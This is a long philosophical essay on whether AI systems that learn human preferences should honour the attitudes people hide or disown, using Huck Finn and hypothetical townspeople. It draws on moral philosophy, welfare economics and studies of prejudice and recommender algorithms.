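In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy of about thirteen in the slaveholding South. He travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and becomes his friend. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, because the adults around him have taught him so. But when two men come looking for runaway slaves, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards feels that he has done wrong. Later he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it.

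Huck sincerely rejects his loyalty to Jim, even though it influences what he does. An assistant that followed the self-disavowal test would ignore that loyalty and post the letter.

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call what Huck does *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and the usual examples are people who give in to temptation. In the inverse case, the person does the right thing against his better judgement. Arpaly and Schroeder think that such people deserve praise, and that theories which identify the "Real Self" with reflective reason or higher-order volitions can't explain why.

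The explanation depends on Huck's reasons for helping. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, compares two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because an accountant urged it. The donations do equal good, but the compassionate donor deserves more praise. On Arpaly's reading, Huck is like that donor. During their time on the raft, he has come to respond to Jim's personhood, which is what makes helping Jim right, even though Huck couldn't state this as a reason and thinks all the reasons count against helping.

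That explains why the motive may be better than his principles, but not why it should be more truly his. To explain the second point, Arpaly and Schroeder propose a "Whole Self" theory, on which a person deserves more praise or blame for an action the more fully the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into his personality. They are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with his other deep beliefs and desires. Huck's loyalty to Jim grew out of weeks of shared danger, and it affects much of what he notices and does. His belief about runaway slaves is something he recites, and it conflicts with nearly everything he feels about Jim.

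The theory does well with Martin and Judith. Martin's attraction has lasted since boyhood, and it is probably bound up with whom he misses and how he imagines growing old. Judith's coolness conflicts with her kindness and sense of fairness, and losing it would change little else about her. So a test of integration would count his attraction as his own and her coolness as marginal, without requiring a judgment about which is good. But Martin's faith may be as deep as his attraction, in which case the theory implies that he is divided. The theory also gives the wrong result for a man who grew up hating the minority, built his friendships and politics around the hatred, and began to reject it only a month ago. It would count the hatred as his own, because the hatred is far better integrated than his rejection of it.

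### Can reflective endorsement be defended?

A defender of reflective endorsement can accept that Huck does the better thing and still deny that he does it freely. Gurrola points out that people's reflective values include much besides morality, such as an artist's wish to be a good artist, and that an action can be unfree because it conflicts with any of these values. On this view, Huck's loyalty makes him do something good against his will. Another reply grants that Huck isn't to blame for failing to see that he should help Jim, but denies that he deserves praise for acting against what he believes.

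These replies defend the philosophical theory in a way that undermines the test. If Huck's own will was to turn Jim in, an AI that served his will would have to help him do it. The designers could prevent this by adding a moral limit that protects other people, but that limit wouldn't help Martin, because his disavowal threatens only himself.

*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* offers a more useful reply. It argues that Huck shows what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a *moral incapacity*, not inverse akrasia. Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim because of his sense of who he is morally. If that is right, Huck is mistaken about his own values. His loyalty is one of the values he lives by, and when he condemns himself, he is repeating a rule that never became one of them. Watson's theory allows this too, because he thinks a value may not really be a person's own if she is never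 inclined to act on it.

But this reply doesn't help Martin. He acts on his disavowal every evening when he avoids the bar, and he sees his faith as an important part of who he is. To discount his disavowal, a defender would have to say that Martin hasn't reflected well enough, perhaps because he has never met a contented gay couple or imagined himself in one. That may be true, but then someone has to predict what he would think after better reflection, and people who make such predictions tend to have their own views about homosexuality.

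### Observers find the self they approve of

Huck's case persuades almost every modern reader. That may be because almost every modern reader thinks slavery is wrong.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people's moral views affect where they locate someone's true self. WORLD magazine's *The real me* gives the wording of one item, about a man who used to be homosexual but is now married to a woman and no longer has sex with men. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within him had always been calling him to stop, "and then this true self emerged". Conservatives agreed and liberals didn't, but the pattern reversed for changes that liberals approve of.

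De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues describe another study, even closer to Martin's case, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*. Participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to assign the desire to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to assign the belief to it.

The original samples were small, with 130 people in the first study and 201 in the second. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans recruited online. In the second study, each participant read about eight people who had changed. Four had changed in a conservative direction, such as from homosexuality to heterosexuality or from atheism to religion, and four in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian views. Participants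 rated from 1 to 9 how much each change was due to the person's true self emerging.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes that fitted their own politics, and the effect was much larger than in 2014. The averages don't show that either side refused to see a true self in the other kind of change, since even liberals rated conservative changes close to the middle of the scale. Only one of the four conservative changes was about being gay, so the figures reflect political direction in general.

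The first study used changes that nearly everyone judges the same way, such as from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect. On a similar scale, participants rated good changes 6.81 on average and bad changes 5.23. They also chose whether each change came from the person's true self or from his "surface self", which Lee and Feldman described as "the things that this person learned from society or others". When someone began to respect minorities, 32% chose the surface self, compared with 43% when someone began to mistreat them. People can learn either attitude from others, but participants were somewhat less likely to see the good one as learned.

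De Freitas and colleagues found this tendency even among Americans with an explicitly low opinion of other people, and to a similar degree in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. But *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits*, a preprint with four studies and 2,911 participants, found that people don't always think a life of moral excellence brings someone closest to his true self.

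These results also cast doubt on the argument for the test that uses Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Readers see his craving as alien to him, apparently because he rejects it, but most also think that using heroin is bad. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, people tend to think that the part of someone drawing her to heroin isn't her true self, whichever part she rejects. Rejecting a good desire doesn't make it seem alien in the same way. The addict is therefore weaker evidence than he seems for the claim that rejecting a desire removes its authority. Watson's argument is less affected because it rests on the person's reasons, not on readers' sense of who she really is.

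Anyone who sorts authentic disavowals from inauthentic ones is open to the same influence, whether as a therapist, a friend or a paid annotator. If a company trained an AI on such judgements, mostly liberal annotators would probably teach it to discount Martin's disavowal, and mostly conservative ones to respect it. The AI would mostly have learned its annotators' politics, though it would seem to have learned something about authenticity. In Lee and Feldman's whole sample, where liberals outnumbered conservatives by almost two to one, liberal changes averaged 5.88 and conservative changes 5.51. A different mix of participants could have reversed the order.

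Agreement among annotators wouldn't settle the matter either. They might all accept Judith's disavowal because they all disapprove of racial bias. Martin's own judgement isn't neutral either. Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves, on average, 82.8 out of 100 for goodness and 15.0 for badness. If Martin also sees his true self as good, his belief that the attraction is bad is enough to make it feel like something outside him.

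*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their motives should stop talking about real selves. That may be good advice for deciding how much praise Huck deserves, but an AI that serves Martin still has to decide which side of his conflict to act on.

### A condition on history

The philosopher John Christman has argued since the early 1990s that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. In his early version, the desire is her own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. That process also must not have impaired her ability to reflect on it, and she must not be deceiving herself. In his later work, the test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she considered its history.

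Applied to the self-disavowal test, this means that a person's rejection of an attitude counts only if she wouldn't repudiate the way she came to reject it.

Franklin and colleagues make a related proposal for AI. They hold that satisfying people's preferences about their preferences isn't enough, because people also have preferences about how their preferences form. They cite an argument that unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand correctly why they want what they want. This argument rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

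A ban on unconscious influence would deal with Judith's coolness. Gurrola reports that exposure to a stereotype is often enough to affect how someone sorts people, even if she thinks the stereotype is false. Judith never agreed to this influence and would object if she saw it happening. But the ban does little in Martin's case, because his church taught him openly, every Sunday, and he could explain exactly why he believes what he does. Christman's condition is more demanding because it depends on what Martin thinks of how he was taught.

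If Martin thinks back over the sermons, his father's threats and the other boy who left town, he might conclude that people frightened him into his belief before he was old enough to judge it. His disavowal then fails the condition, so the test no longer excludes his attraction from the preferences the AI should learn. This repairs the test without requiring an outsider to decide whether homosexuality is wrong.

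But he might just as well look back with gratitude, thinking that the adults around him were strict because they loved him and that he would have gone astray without them. Moon and Tobin's finding about sincere care makes this reaction quite likely. If he does react this way, the disavowal passes the test, even though the stigma has shaped both the belief and his opinion of how he acquired it. This is the same regress that troubled Frankfurt's theory, because we can also ask how Martin acquired the standards he uses to judge his history.

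Judith's disavowal has a similar history. She learned at school that prejudice is shameful, perhaps on the day a teacher humiliated a classmate for using a slur. Howard still keeps quiet about his opinion because his customers would punish him for it, so her town clearly enforces its egalitarian standards. A young man who hid views like Howard's for twenty years might become sincerely ashamed of them, as Martin did of his attraction. If Judith and Martin each approve of the lesson they learned, both disavowals meet the condition.

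Christman's requirement that the process must not impair reflection might reveal a difference, and we can apply it without reference to what the person came to believe. We can ask whether the adults punished questions, whether the child could hear the other side or leave, and whether the adult can now consider giving up the belief without panic. These questions would expose many disavowals that stigma produced. They would also expose some egalitarian ones, because schools and workplaces sometimes punish questions too. That is a fair result for a condition on history, but it won't always separate Martin from Judith, since he may have had a gentle pastor who welcomed argument and she may have had a bullying teacher.

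Another way to separate the two cases is to check the factual claims behind each disavowal. If Martin rejects his attraction partly because his church told him that gay men always end up alone, he can learn that this is false and see whether he still rejects the attraction. Judith can find out whether the newcomers have done anything to deserve a snub, and her disavowal will probably remain once she knows. Martin may change his mind, but if his disavowal rests on a commandment rather than a prediction, no fact about gay men's lives will refute it. An outsider could call the commandment a worse reason than Judith's only by taking a position on religion and sexual morality.

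So the condition can separate stigma from conviction when the person objects to his upbringing, or when his disavowal depends on ignorance or a fear of asking questions. If he has considered all this and is grateful for his upbringing, the condition can't separate them without a prior moral judgement. Most people who want an AI to treat Judith and this Martin differently probably believe that racial bias is bad and that attraction to men is not. They may be right, but that belief is about the attitudes themselves, and the test was supposed to rely only on the person's own view of them.

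People also change their minds about such lessons, usually with help. Thumma (2024), in *Negotiating a Religious Identity*, describes Good News, an organisation of conservative gay Christians whose members come to value their homosexuality while remaining distinctively evangelical. They learned this attitude from a group, as Martin learned his disavowal, but that isn't enough to discount it, because people learn nearly all their attitudes from others. Unlike Martin, perhaps, the members of Good News know what it is like to live with the same desire both when they disavow it and when they endorse it.

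An assistant could tell Martin that such groups exist, but doing so would not be neutral. If it asks him whether his church frightened him into his beliefs, it suggests an answer, as it does when it chooses which parts of his past to mention. The assistant would influence him less if he raised the subject himself, but he may have spent thirty years learning not to raise it.

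## What does the test do with prejudices that people hide but endorse?

Martin's disavowal was open to doubt because of how he arrived at it. Howard has disavowed nothing, so under the self-disavowal test an AI system should learn his opinion that the newcomers should not have come.

The table below sorts hidden attitudes by the person's reason for hiding them and by their subject. "Dissent" here means an unpopular attitude that isn't hostile to any group of people.

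| Reason for hiding | Dissent | Prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of sanction | Pavel thinks the town should stop paying for its festival. The test recovers this. | Howard thinks the newcomers should not have come. The test recovers this. |
| Self-rejection | Huck Finn is loyal to Jim, in a society that keeps slaves, and condemns himself for it. The test leaves this out. | Judith feels cool towards the newcomers and wishes she didn't. The test leaves this out. |

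The test gives the same result across each row because it ignores the content of the preference. Most people will like its results for Pavel and Judith, but it discards something good in Huck's case and keeps something bad in Howard's.

Howard wouldn't accept the column headings. He thinks he and Pavel are in the same position, since each has an unpopular view of how the town should be run and neither can safely say so. Anyone who wants an AI to treat the two men differently has to give a reason other than disliking Howard's opinion more.

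The harm from learning this opinion depends on what the system does. An assistant that works only for Howard might suggest a plumber from an old local family. But a housing office model trained on the whole town's hidden preferences might put the newcomers last in the queue for flats.

### Are there people like Howard?

List experiments have found little sign that people understate racial prejudice on average, so Howard's cell might be nearly empty. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2015), in *The motivation to express prejudice*, give some reason to think it isn't. Older scales measure people's internal and external motivation to avoid prejudice. Someone with a low internal score may see nothing wrong with prejudice and still have no wish to express any. The new scale measures that wish, using statements such as "My beliefs motivate me to express negative views about Black people", and has another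 version about gay men. The researchers tested the scale in seven studies with more than 6,000 participants, most of them introductory psychology students at one American university.

Most of these students had little of this motivation. In the first study, of 878 participants, the average score for the version about Black people was 1.92 out of 9, and more than a third of the students gave every statement the lowest rating. But the scores predicted behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers pressed White students to write an essay in favour of a campus organisation for friendships between Black and White students, and those with higher scores refused more often. Across the experiment, higher scorers also left more negative comments about the organisation under their own essays.

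In another experiment, 183 students read about three invented politicians, two of whom supported a ban on same-sex marriage. Students who were more motivated to express prejudice against gay men were more likely to vote for a supporter of the ban, and they felt that these candidates' morals matched their own. This is fairly good evidence that they endorsed their prejudice, but it doesn't show that they hid it, because the motivation predicted which candidate's T-shirt they put on for a discussion about as strongly as it predicted their secret ballots.

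The evidence of hiding comes from people with low internal and high external motivation, who fear disapproval but have no standard of their own against prejudice. Forscher and colleagues found in seven large surveys that these people scored highest on their scale. They also report that in earlier experiments these people were the most negative towards other groups, especially when they could escape public censure. The bogus pipeline experiment fits this pattern.

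In 2009, Plant and Devine published the experiment that comes closest to Howard's case. Before meeting a Black partner, participants could spend as long as they liked on a programme for reducing prejudice. People with low internal and high external motivation spent a fairly long time on it when they heard that it would reduce prejudice their partner could detect. They spent much less time when they heard that it would also reduce undetectable prejudice, and the most time when they heard that it would reduce detectable prejudice but increase the undetectable kind. People who merely feared disapproval would have had no reason to avoid losing their undetectable prejudice, so these participants apparently wanted to keep it.

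Implicit measures would be no help in finding them. Among 963 students, the correlation between the scale and the race IAT was only 0.06.

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, used a cash offer to measure how much people hide such views. Between August and October 2018, they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area through an online survey company. They offered each participant an extra dollar to authorise a donation, at no cost to themselves, to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants to reduce legal and illegal immigration. The offer quoted the federation's founder's opinion that European-American society can only persist with a clear European-American majority, so participants knew what they would be supporting.

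Half the participants read that the results would appear online only as percentages. The others read that their individual decisions would appear there, in wording that hinted their names might too. The researchers also varied how popular anti-immigrant views seemed to be locally, without telling anyone anything false. In the 2016 election, Donald Trump had won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Half the participants learned that Trump had won the metropolitan area, and half that Clinton had won the county. The share who authorised the donation was as follows.

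| What participants learned | Private decision | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

Among people who had read about Clinton's victory, donations were about a third lower in public than in private. Among those who had read about Trump's, there was no significant difference. Private donation rates were nearly the same in both groups, which suggests that the news changed what people were willing to show others rather than what they thought. People who had read about Trump's victory guessed on average that 50.1% of Pittsburgh voters agreed with the founder's opinion, compared with 42.6% among those who had read about Clinton's. But they guessed after deciding whether to donate, so that decision may have influenced their guesses.

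Unlike Howard, some private donors may have had no view about immigration and just wanted the dollar, and they too might have declined it in public to avoid looking bad. Others may want less immigration because of wages or housing. Bursztyn and colleagues call the donation xenophobic, which is reasonable given the quotation, but some donors would dispute the word.

The voters in Forscher and colleagues' experiment endorsed a prejudice but didn't clearly hide it. What the Pittsburgh donors hid may not always have been prejudice. Of these groups, only the people who tried to keep their prejudice and conceal it clearly both endorsed and hid a prejudice. This shows that some people belong in Howard's cell, but not how many.

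The Pittsburgh result suggests that stigma would not reliably keep Howard's opinion out of a system that learns only from what people say in public. Such a system would have recorded 20% support in one group and 33% in the other, although their private support was the same. Stigma no longer keeps such opinions out once people think it has weakened, and while it does, it also silences Pavel.

Where prejudice is popular, fear can even make people express prejudice they don't hold. Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to split two dollars with a donor from the first experiment. The Democrats gave him more if he had made his decision in public in an area where Trump won. The researchers suggest this is because he might only have been going along with his neighbours. In such a place, the self-disavowal test would recover the tolerance people were hiding.

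### Excluding preferences because of what they are about

A designer could instead choose a filter deliberately. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, mostly to repair utilitarian theories that add up everyone's preferences. Suppose 1,000 residents would each gain one unit of satisfaction if 80 newcomers left town, and each newcomer would lose ten. The residents' total gain of 1,000 exceeds the newcomers' total loss of 800, so under such a theory the newcomers should be made to leave.

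The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, avoids this result in two steps. He first replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were calm enough to choose well. He then excludes clearly antisocial preferences, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that moral duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from consideration.

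Harsanyi's first step is close to the self-disavowal test. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he says that if a drug addict decides after careful reflection to quit, and shows he is serious by, for example, seeking medical help, then quitting is his real preference even if he keeps giving in. If the addict decides after the same reflection that he is better off with the drug, Harsanyi says we have to accept that too. He thought this step also needed a limit on the content of preferences.

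Harsanyi's limit wouldn't affect Pavel, who bears nobody any ill will. But it could silence other dissenters, because resentment is on the list. If the newcomers resent the residents who snub them, they have good reason to, but a careless official could exclude their hostility along with Howard's. Harsanyi leaves the decision to whoever calculates the social total. He admits that an earlier philosopher distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear formal criterion, and he doesn't supply one himself.

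In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I get, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He objected to counting external preferences because they make a person's share depend on how much others respect or like her. The 1,000 residents in the example have external preferences, so only the newcomers' losses would count. Howard's wish that the newcomers had stayed away is also external. His choice of plumber looks personal, but Dworkin noticed that personal preferences can depend on external ones, as when a White student wants White classmates because he thinks less of Black people.

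This filter is appealing because it doesn't depend on which views are popular. It is also drastic, because it excludes kind preferences along with hostile ones. A White abolitionist in Huck's society wanted freedom for other people, so his preference would not count, though the slaves' own would count in full. Even Pavel's view counts only if he wants the festival money back for himself. If he wants the town to spend it on somebody else's children, his preference is external. The rule is formal enough for anyone to apply in easy cases, but somebody has to judge which personal preferences are parasitic. Dworkin doubted that voting could separate them, which was one of his reasons for giving people rights that no majority can override.

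The political theorist Robert Goodin called this sort of exclusion "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. He distinguishes filters on the output of a collective decision, such as a right that blocks a result however many people want it, from filters on the input, which keep certain preferences out of the count. He defends input filters partly by arguing that people have several sets of preferences at once. When they have to decide something together in public, they tend to put forward the preferences they could defend to others, and so do much of the laundering themselves.

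Self-laundering would keep Howard's opinion back, but it would probably keep Pavel's back too. Pavel could defend his view, but he stays quiet because his coworkers would punish him for it. Each person nominally decides what to put forward, but the Pittsburgh experiment shows how much that decision can depend on who seems to be watching. Self-laundering is therefore the riskiest of these filters for suppressed dissent, unless the audience is unusually fair.

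The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 why preferences about other people's private lives cause problems even without malice. In his example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Prude won't read the book and Lewd will. Yet both would prefer Prude to read it instead. Respecting each man's private choice therefore conflicts with giving both what they prefer, because each has a preference about what the other reads. Later writers call such preferences meddlesome or nosy.

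A filter against meddlesome preferences protects minorities better than the other filters do, since it stops a majority's wishes from controlling their private lives. Pavel's preference about the town budget passes, because the budget is everyone's business. Howard's wish to choose his own company also passes, but a wish to decide who lives next door does not. The difficulty is deciding where private life ends. Residents who dislike the newcomers' music or clothes may say that these are public matters, and in some towns they would win a vote on it.

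Sen later suggested that a person might have a meddlesome preference and choose not to have it count. The self-disavowal test doesn't allow for this. Howard could say that he would rather the newcomers hadn't come, but that where they live is none of his business. He wouldn't be disowning his opinion, but an AI that left it out of decisions about the newcomers would be doing as he asked. An AI should at least ask people whether they want such a preference to count, because if they withdraw it, nobody else has to judge it. Asking won't settle the matter if Howard wants his opinion to count.

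*Whose?*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, uses Sen's distinction to ask when an AI assistant should override what its user wants, which it calls illiberal assistance. In its main example, an AI helps researchers review one another's papers, and one reviewer is habitually harsh. The people whose papers he reviews have a stake in what the assistant learns from him, even though they never use it, just as the newcomers have a stake in what Howard's assistant learns. The chapter lists several candidates for who should decide, including designers, users, regulators and professional bodies, and argues that no technical choice avoids the question.

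### A floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a limit designed for AI from the start. They argue that developers should not align AI with people's aggregated preferences at all. They also object to a system that faithfully represents every group's views on outsiders or gender roles, writing that "It gives bias a menu." An AI should instead aim at competence, which means solving the user's problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Once it meets these requirements, it can adapt to local customs and to real disagreements about values, such as whether to favor growth or conservation.

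The defence of the floor against the charge of Western bias is that none of its parts depends on what a population prefers. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. The floor therefore protects dissenters who are right when most people are wrong.

But the floor may not exclude Howard's opinion. If he thinks the newcomers commit burglaries and they don't, the requirement of accuracy rules out that belief. If he refuses to serve them in his shop, he may be breaking the law. If he simply doesn't want them around, he has made no false claim and broken no rule. Kazeev and Phan say that views about gender roles have no external benchmark, and that an AI should adapt to people's values where there is no such benchmark and the floor is not at stake. By that reasoning,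 plain dislike of a group could count as a disagreement that an AI should accommodate, which they clearly don't want.

Lawfulness is also the part of the floor most likely to silence a minority. Kazeev and Phan don't define it as obedience to every statute, and they say that no output can meet the floor if a law compels an AI to assert falsehoods. But they accept that developers will comply with laws that require omissions, preferably while disclosing this. A government that bans discussion of a minority's grievances could therefore get an AI to refuse to discuss them. Kazeev and Phan would leave control of the floor largely with existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes, and publish each version so that affected communities can challenge it. That is more open than most of the older proposals, though a small and frightened community may be unable to challenge it.

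### The test first, or a content limit alone?

A system that followed Harsanyi's order would first determine which attitudes a person endorses, then exclude any that would wrong others. It could instead recover every hidden attitude and rely only on that second step, the content limit. With a suitable limit, both arrangements would treat Howard and Pavel the same way, so the choice of which to use depends on cases other than theirs.

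One woman feels an aversion to divorce that she no longer sees any reason for. A content limit would not exclude her aversion, so without the test, her assistant would treat staying married as something she wants. Judith's case is similar. Changing seats on a bus breaks no law and needs no malice, and a limit strict enough to exclude it would have to restrict almost everything people do. The test excludes the preference behind Judith's behavior because she rejects that preference.

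Martin is better off with a content limit alone. His attraction to men wrongs nobody, so a sensible limit would keep both it and his faith, and the assistant would have to take both seriously. The self-disavowal test removes the attraction, and a limit applied afterwards can't restore it. With a content limit alone, the system also doesn't have to work out why people hide things, which is difficult even in a laboratory. A designer who thinks most disavowals come from shame should probably prefer a content limit alone.

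The order of the test and the limit matters because asking people what they stand by can change their minds, as well as remove attitudes they disavow. Howard may drop his opinion once he has seen the burglary figures, leaving the limit nothing to exclude. Putting the test first also leaves fewer attitudes for an outsider to judge. The test removes Judith's coolness before anyone has to decide whether it amounts to prejudice, so the limit doesn't have to be broad enough to include it. That seems reason enough to put the test first, with an exception for disavowals like Martin's that may come from stigma.

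An AI can learn that Howard holds his opinion without helping him act on it against anyone, so the limit could apply to what the AI does rather than what it learns. In Goodin's terms, this would be a filter on the output. An advantage is that the town could find out how many people share Howard's view, which it would need to know before it could answer them.

### Does a content limit hand the majority a censor?

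Some people would object to either arrangement because the majority would usually decide which views are too offensive to count, and would tend to pick the ones it already punishes. The first half of the self-disavowal test is meant to recover those views. Pavel's neighbours, for example, could call his opinion an attack on the community. A limit built into a model would also be harder to notice than a ban, and easier to extend.

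Research gives this objection some support. Forscher and colleagues found that people with more motivation to express prejudice against gay men were less likely to agree that opposing same-sex marriage is prejudice, so people disagree about what counts as prejudice. When they gave small groups of students versions of their scale about other targets, the average internal motivation to express negative views was 1.91 out of 9 for Black people and 6.04 for racists. Most of us would defend that difference, but it shows that people who reject one kind of hostility can still want to express another. A majority's idea of what is antisocial may also be terrible. Kazeev and Phan count well over two billion adults in countries where most people reject homosexuality. A limit set by those majorities would exclude Martin's attraction and keep his neighbours' disgust.

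But the majority still has power without the limit. A system that pools preferences gives the most weight to the largest group, as in the example of the 1,000 residents, and if every endorsed preference counts, nothing protects the 80 newcomers. The residents' wishes are a greater danger to the newcomers than a rule against acting on some of those wishes.

The limit is also much harder to use for censorship if it bars an AI from helping to deprive people of homes, work or safety because of the group they belong to, rather than barring offensive opinions. A ban on offensive opinions could easily be used against Pavel, but nothing he wants would deprive anyone of those things. The narrower rule restricts what the AI does for Howard while leaving him free to hold his opinion and argue for it. His assistant could help him write to the council to say that the town has grown too fast, but it could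 not sort job applicants at his shop by surname.

This answer works less well where most people sincerely believe that a minority's private life endangers everyone else, because they will say that their rule protects people's safety too, and no wording of the limit can stop them from saying so. The objectors are therefore right to worry about who writes the limit. The neighbours whose punishments made people hide their views should not write it, and the people it affects need a way to challenge it without first revealing what they are hiding.

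## What do AI systems learn when conduct and avowed views conflict?

A limit on what an AI does for Howard depends on the AI having learned the right things about him and his neighbours. Most recommender systems learn from what people click on and linger over, while chatbot developers rely heavily on the judgements people give when comparing answers. Judith's coolness would show up in her clicks and viewing time, and the view she stands by would show up in her judgements. A designer might therefore be able to apply half of the self-disavowal test simply by choosing judgements as the training data, though research on both kinds of system gives this idea only a little support.

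### Learning from quick choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether an algorithm picks up more prejudice from people's quick choices than from their slow ones. They set the probability that a person clicks on a post $s$ at

$$P(\text{click on } s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u(s)(1 - b g_s)}}$$

where $u(s)$ is how much she values the post, $g_s$ is 1 if someone outside her own group wrote it and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the strength of her bias, which they expect to be larger when she chooses quickly. Suppose Judith values two posts equally, at 2, and her $b$ is 0.25 when she is scrolling. She will click on an old neighbour's post 88% of the time and on a newcomer's 82% of the time. A system that sees only her clicks will conclude that she likes the newcomer's posts less.

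In the first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers attached names suggesting race and gender to the recommendations at random, so the films themselves couldn't explain a preference for one group's recommendations. Some participants had five minutes, were told this wasn't much, and watched a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. The rushed participants favoured recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points. The others favoured them by 1.4 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

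Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and applied both to the same participants, whose choices they had left out of training. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support. The rushed men favoured their own group by 0.5 points and the unhurried men by 0.8, and neither figure was significant. Yet the algorithms trained on their choices favoured own-group recommendations by 3.3 and 1.9 places. The researchers explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise that can hide a small bias, and that ranking turns slight differences in predicted clicks into whole places. This could explain why a bias appeared at all, but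 it explains less well why the rushed men's algorithm was the more biased one, since their own choices showed no more bias than the other men's. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two larger runs with 1,600 white men each, one of which would give the rushed group only a minute. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

Agan and colleagues also studied two of Facebook's ranking systems: News Feed, which orders posts, including those by a user's friends, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported giving more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post, so the researchers expected News Feed to be more biased. Interviewers asked 662 American users to share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 in their feed.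 When users wanted to see two posts equally, News Feed placed the one by someone of their own race 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers detected no such difference in the friend suggestions of 436 of these users. In a smaller study of 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India, the corresponding gap in News Feed was 1.11 places. The researchers again detected none in friend suggestions, but they could not rule out a gap of up to 0.84 places.

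The users' conduct favoured their own group, but their ratings did not. This is Judith's pattern, with the ratings as the avowed view. The researchers had records of recent reactions and comments for 104 of the Americans. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. But users can only react to posts they see, so the feed may have caused part of the 59.9% as well as learned from it.

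The Facebook comparison is only suggestive. Agan and colleagues had no access to the algorithms, which differ in many ways besides how much thought people give to the choices behind them. The two sets of ratings also measure different things, because users rated how familiar each suggested friend was rather than how much they wanted to add that person. The first laboratory experiment is better evidence that haste itself matters.

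A quick reaction isn't necessarily a disowned one, which is a further difficulty for the self-disavowal test. Agan and colleagues treat people's slower choices as their preferences, though they concede that there is no definitive way to know true preferences, and they didn't ask participants what they thought of their own bias. Howard could pass over a newcomer's film just as quickly as Judith. Given fifteen minutes alone, Judith would probably pick more of the newcomers' films, and Howard would not. Comparing a person's quick and slow private choices might therefore help distinguish cases like Judith's from cases like Howard's, but only if both choices are really private.

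An interviewer watched participants in the Facebook study rate posts, so the ratings were not private. Agan and colleagues argue that this made little difference. None of the 50 participants they asked about the study's purpose mentioned race, and hiding a racial preference would have meant keeping a tally over dozens of posts. This argument is persuasive about race, but it would be less persuasive about Pavel, who could reveal his preference with one high rating for a post attacking the summer festival.

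### Asking people what they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The algorithm worked by predicting engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

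Twitter's algorithm selected tweets that expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall (0.06). But they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18), although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this algorithm than with tweets in chronological order.

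Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets they had for each user according to that user's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but while attacks on the user's own side fell, attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users also saw fewer tweets from the other side. The researchers note that this is the reverse of what Agan and colleagues found for race and religion, where people's stated wishes favoured their own group less than the algorithm did, and suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate.

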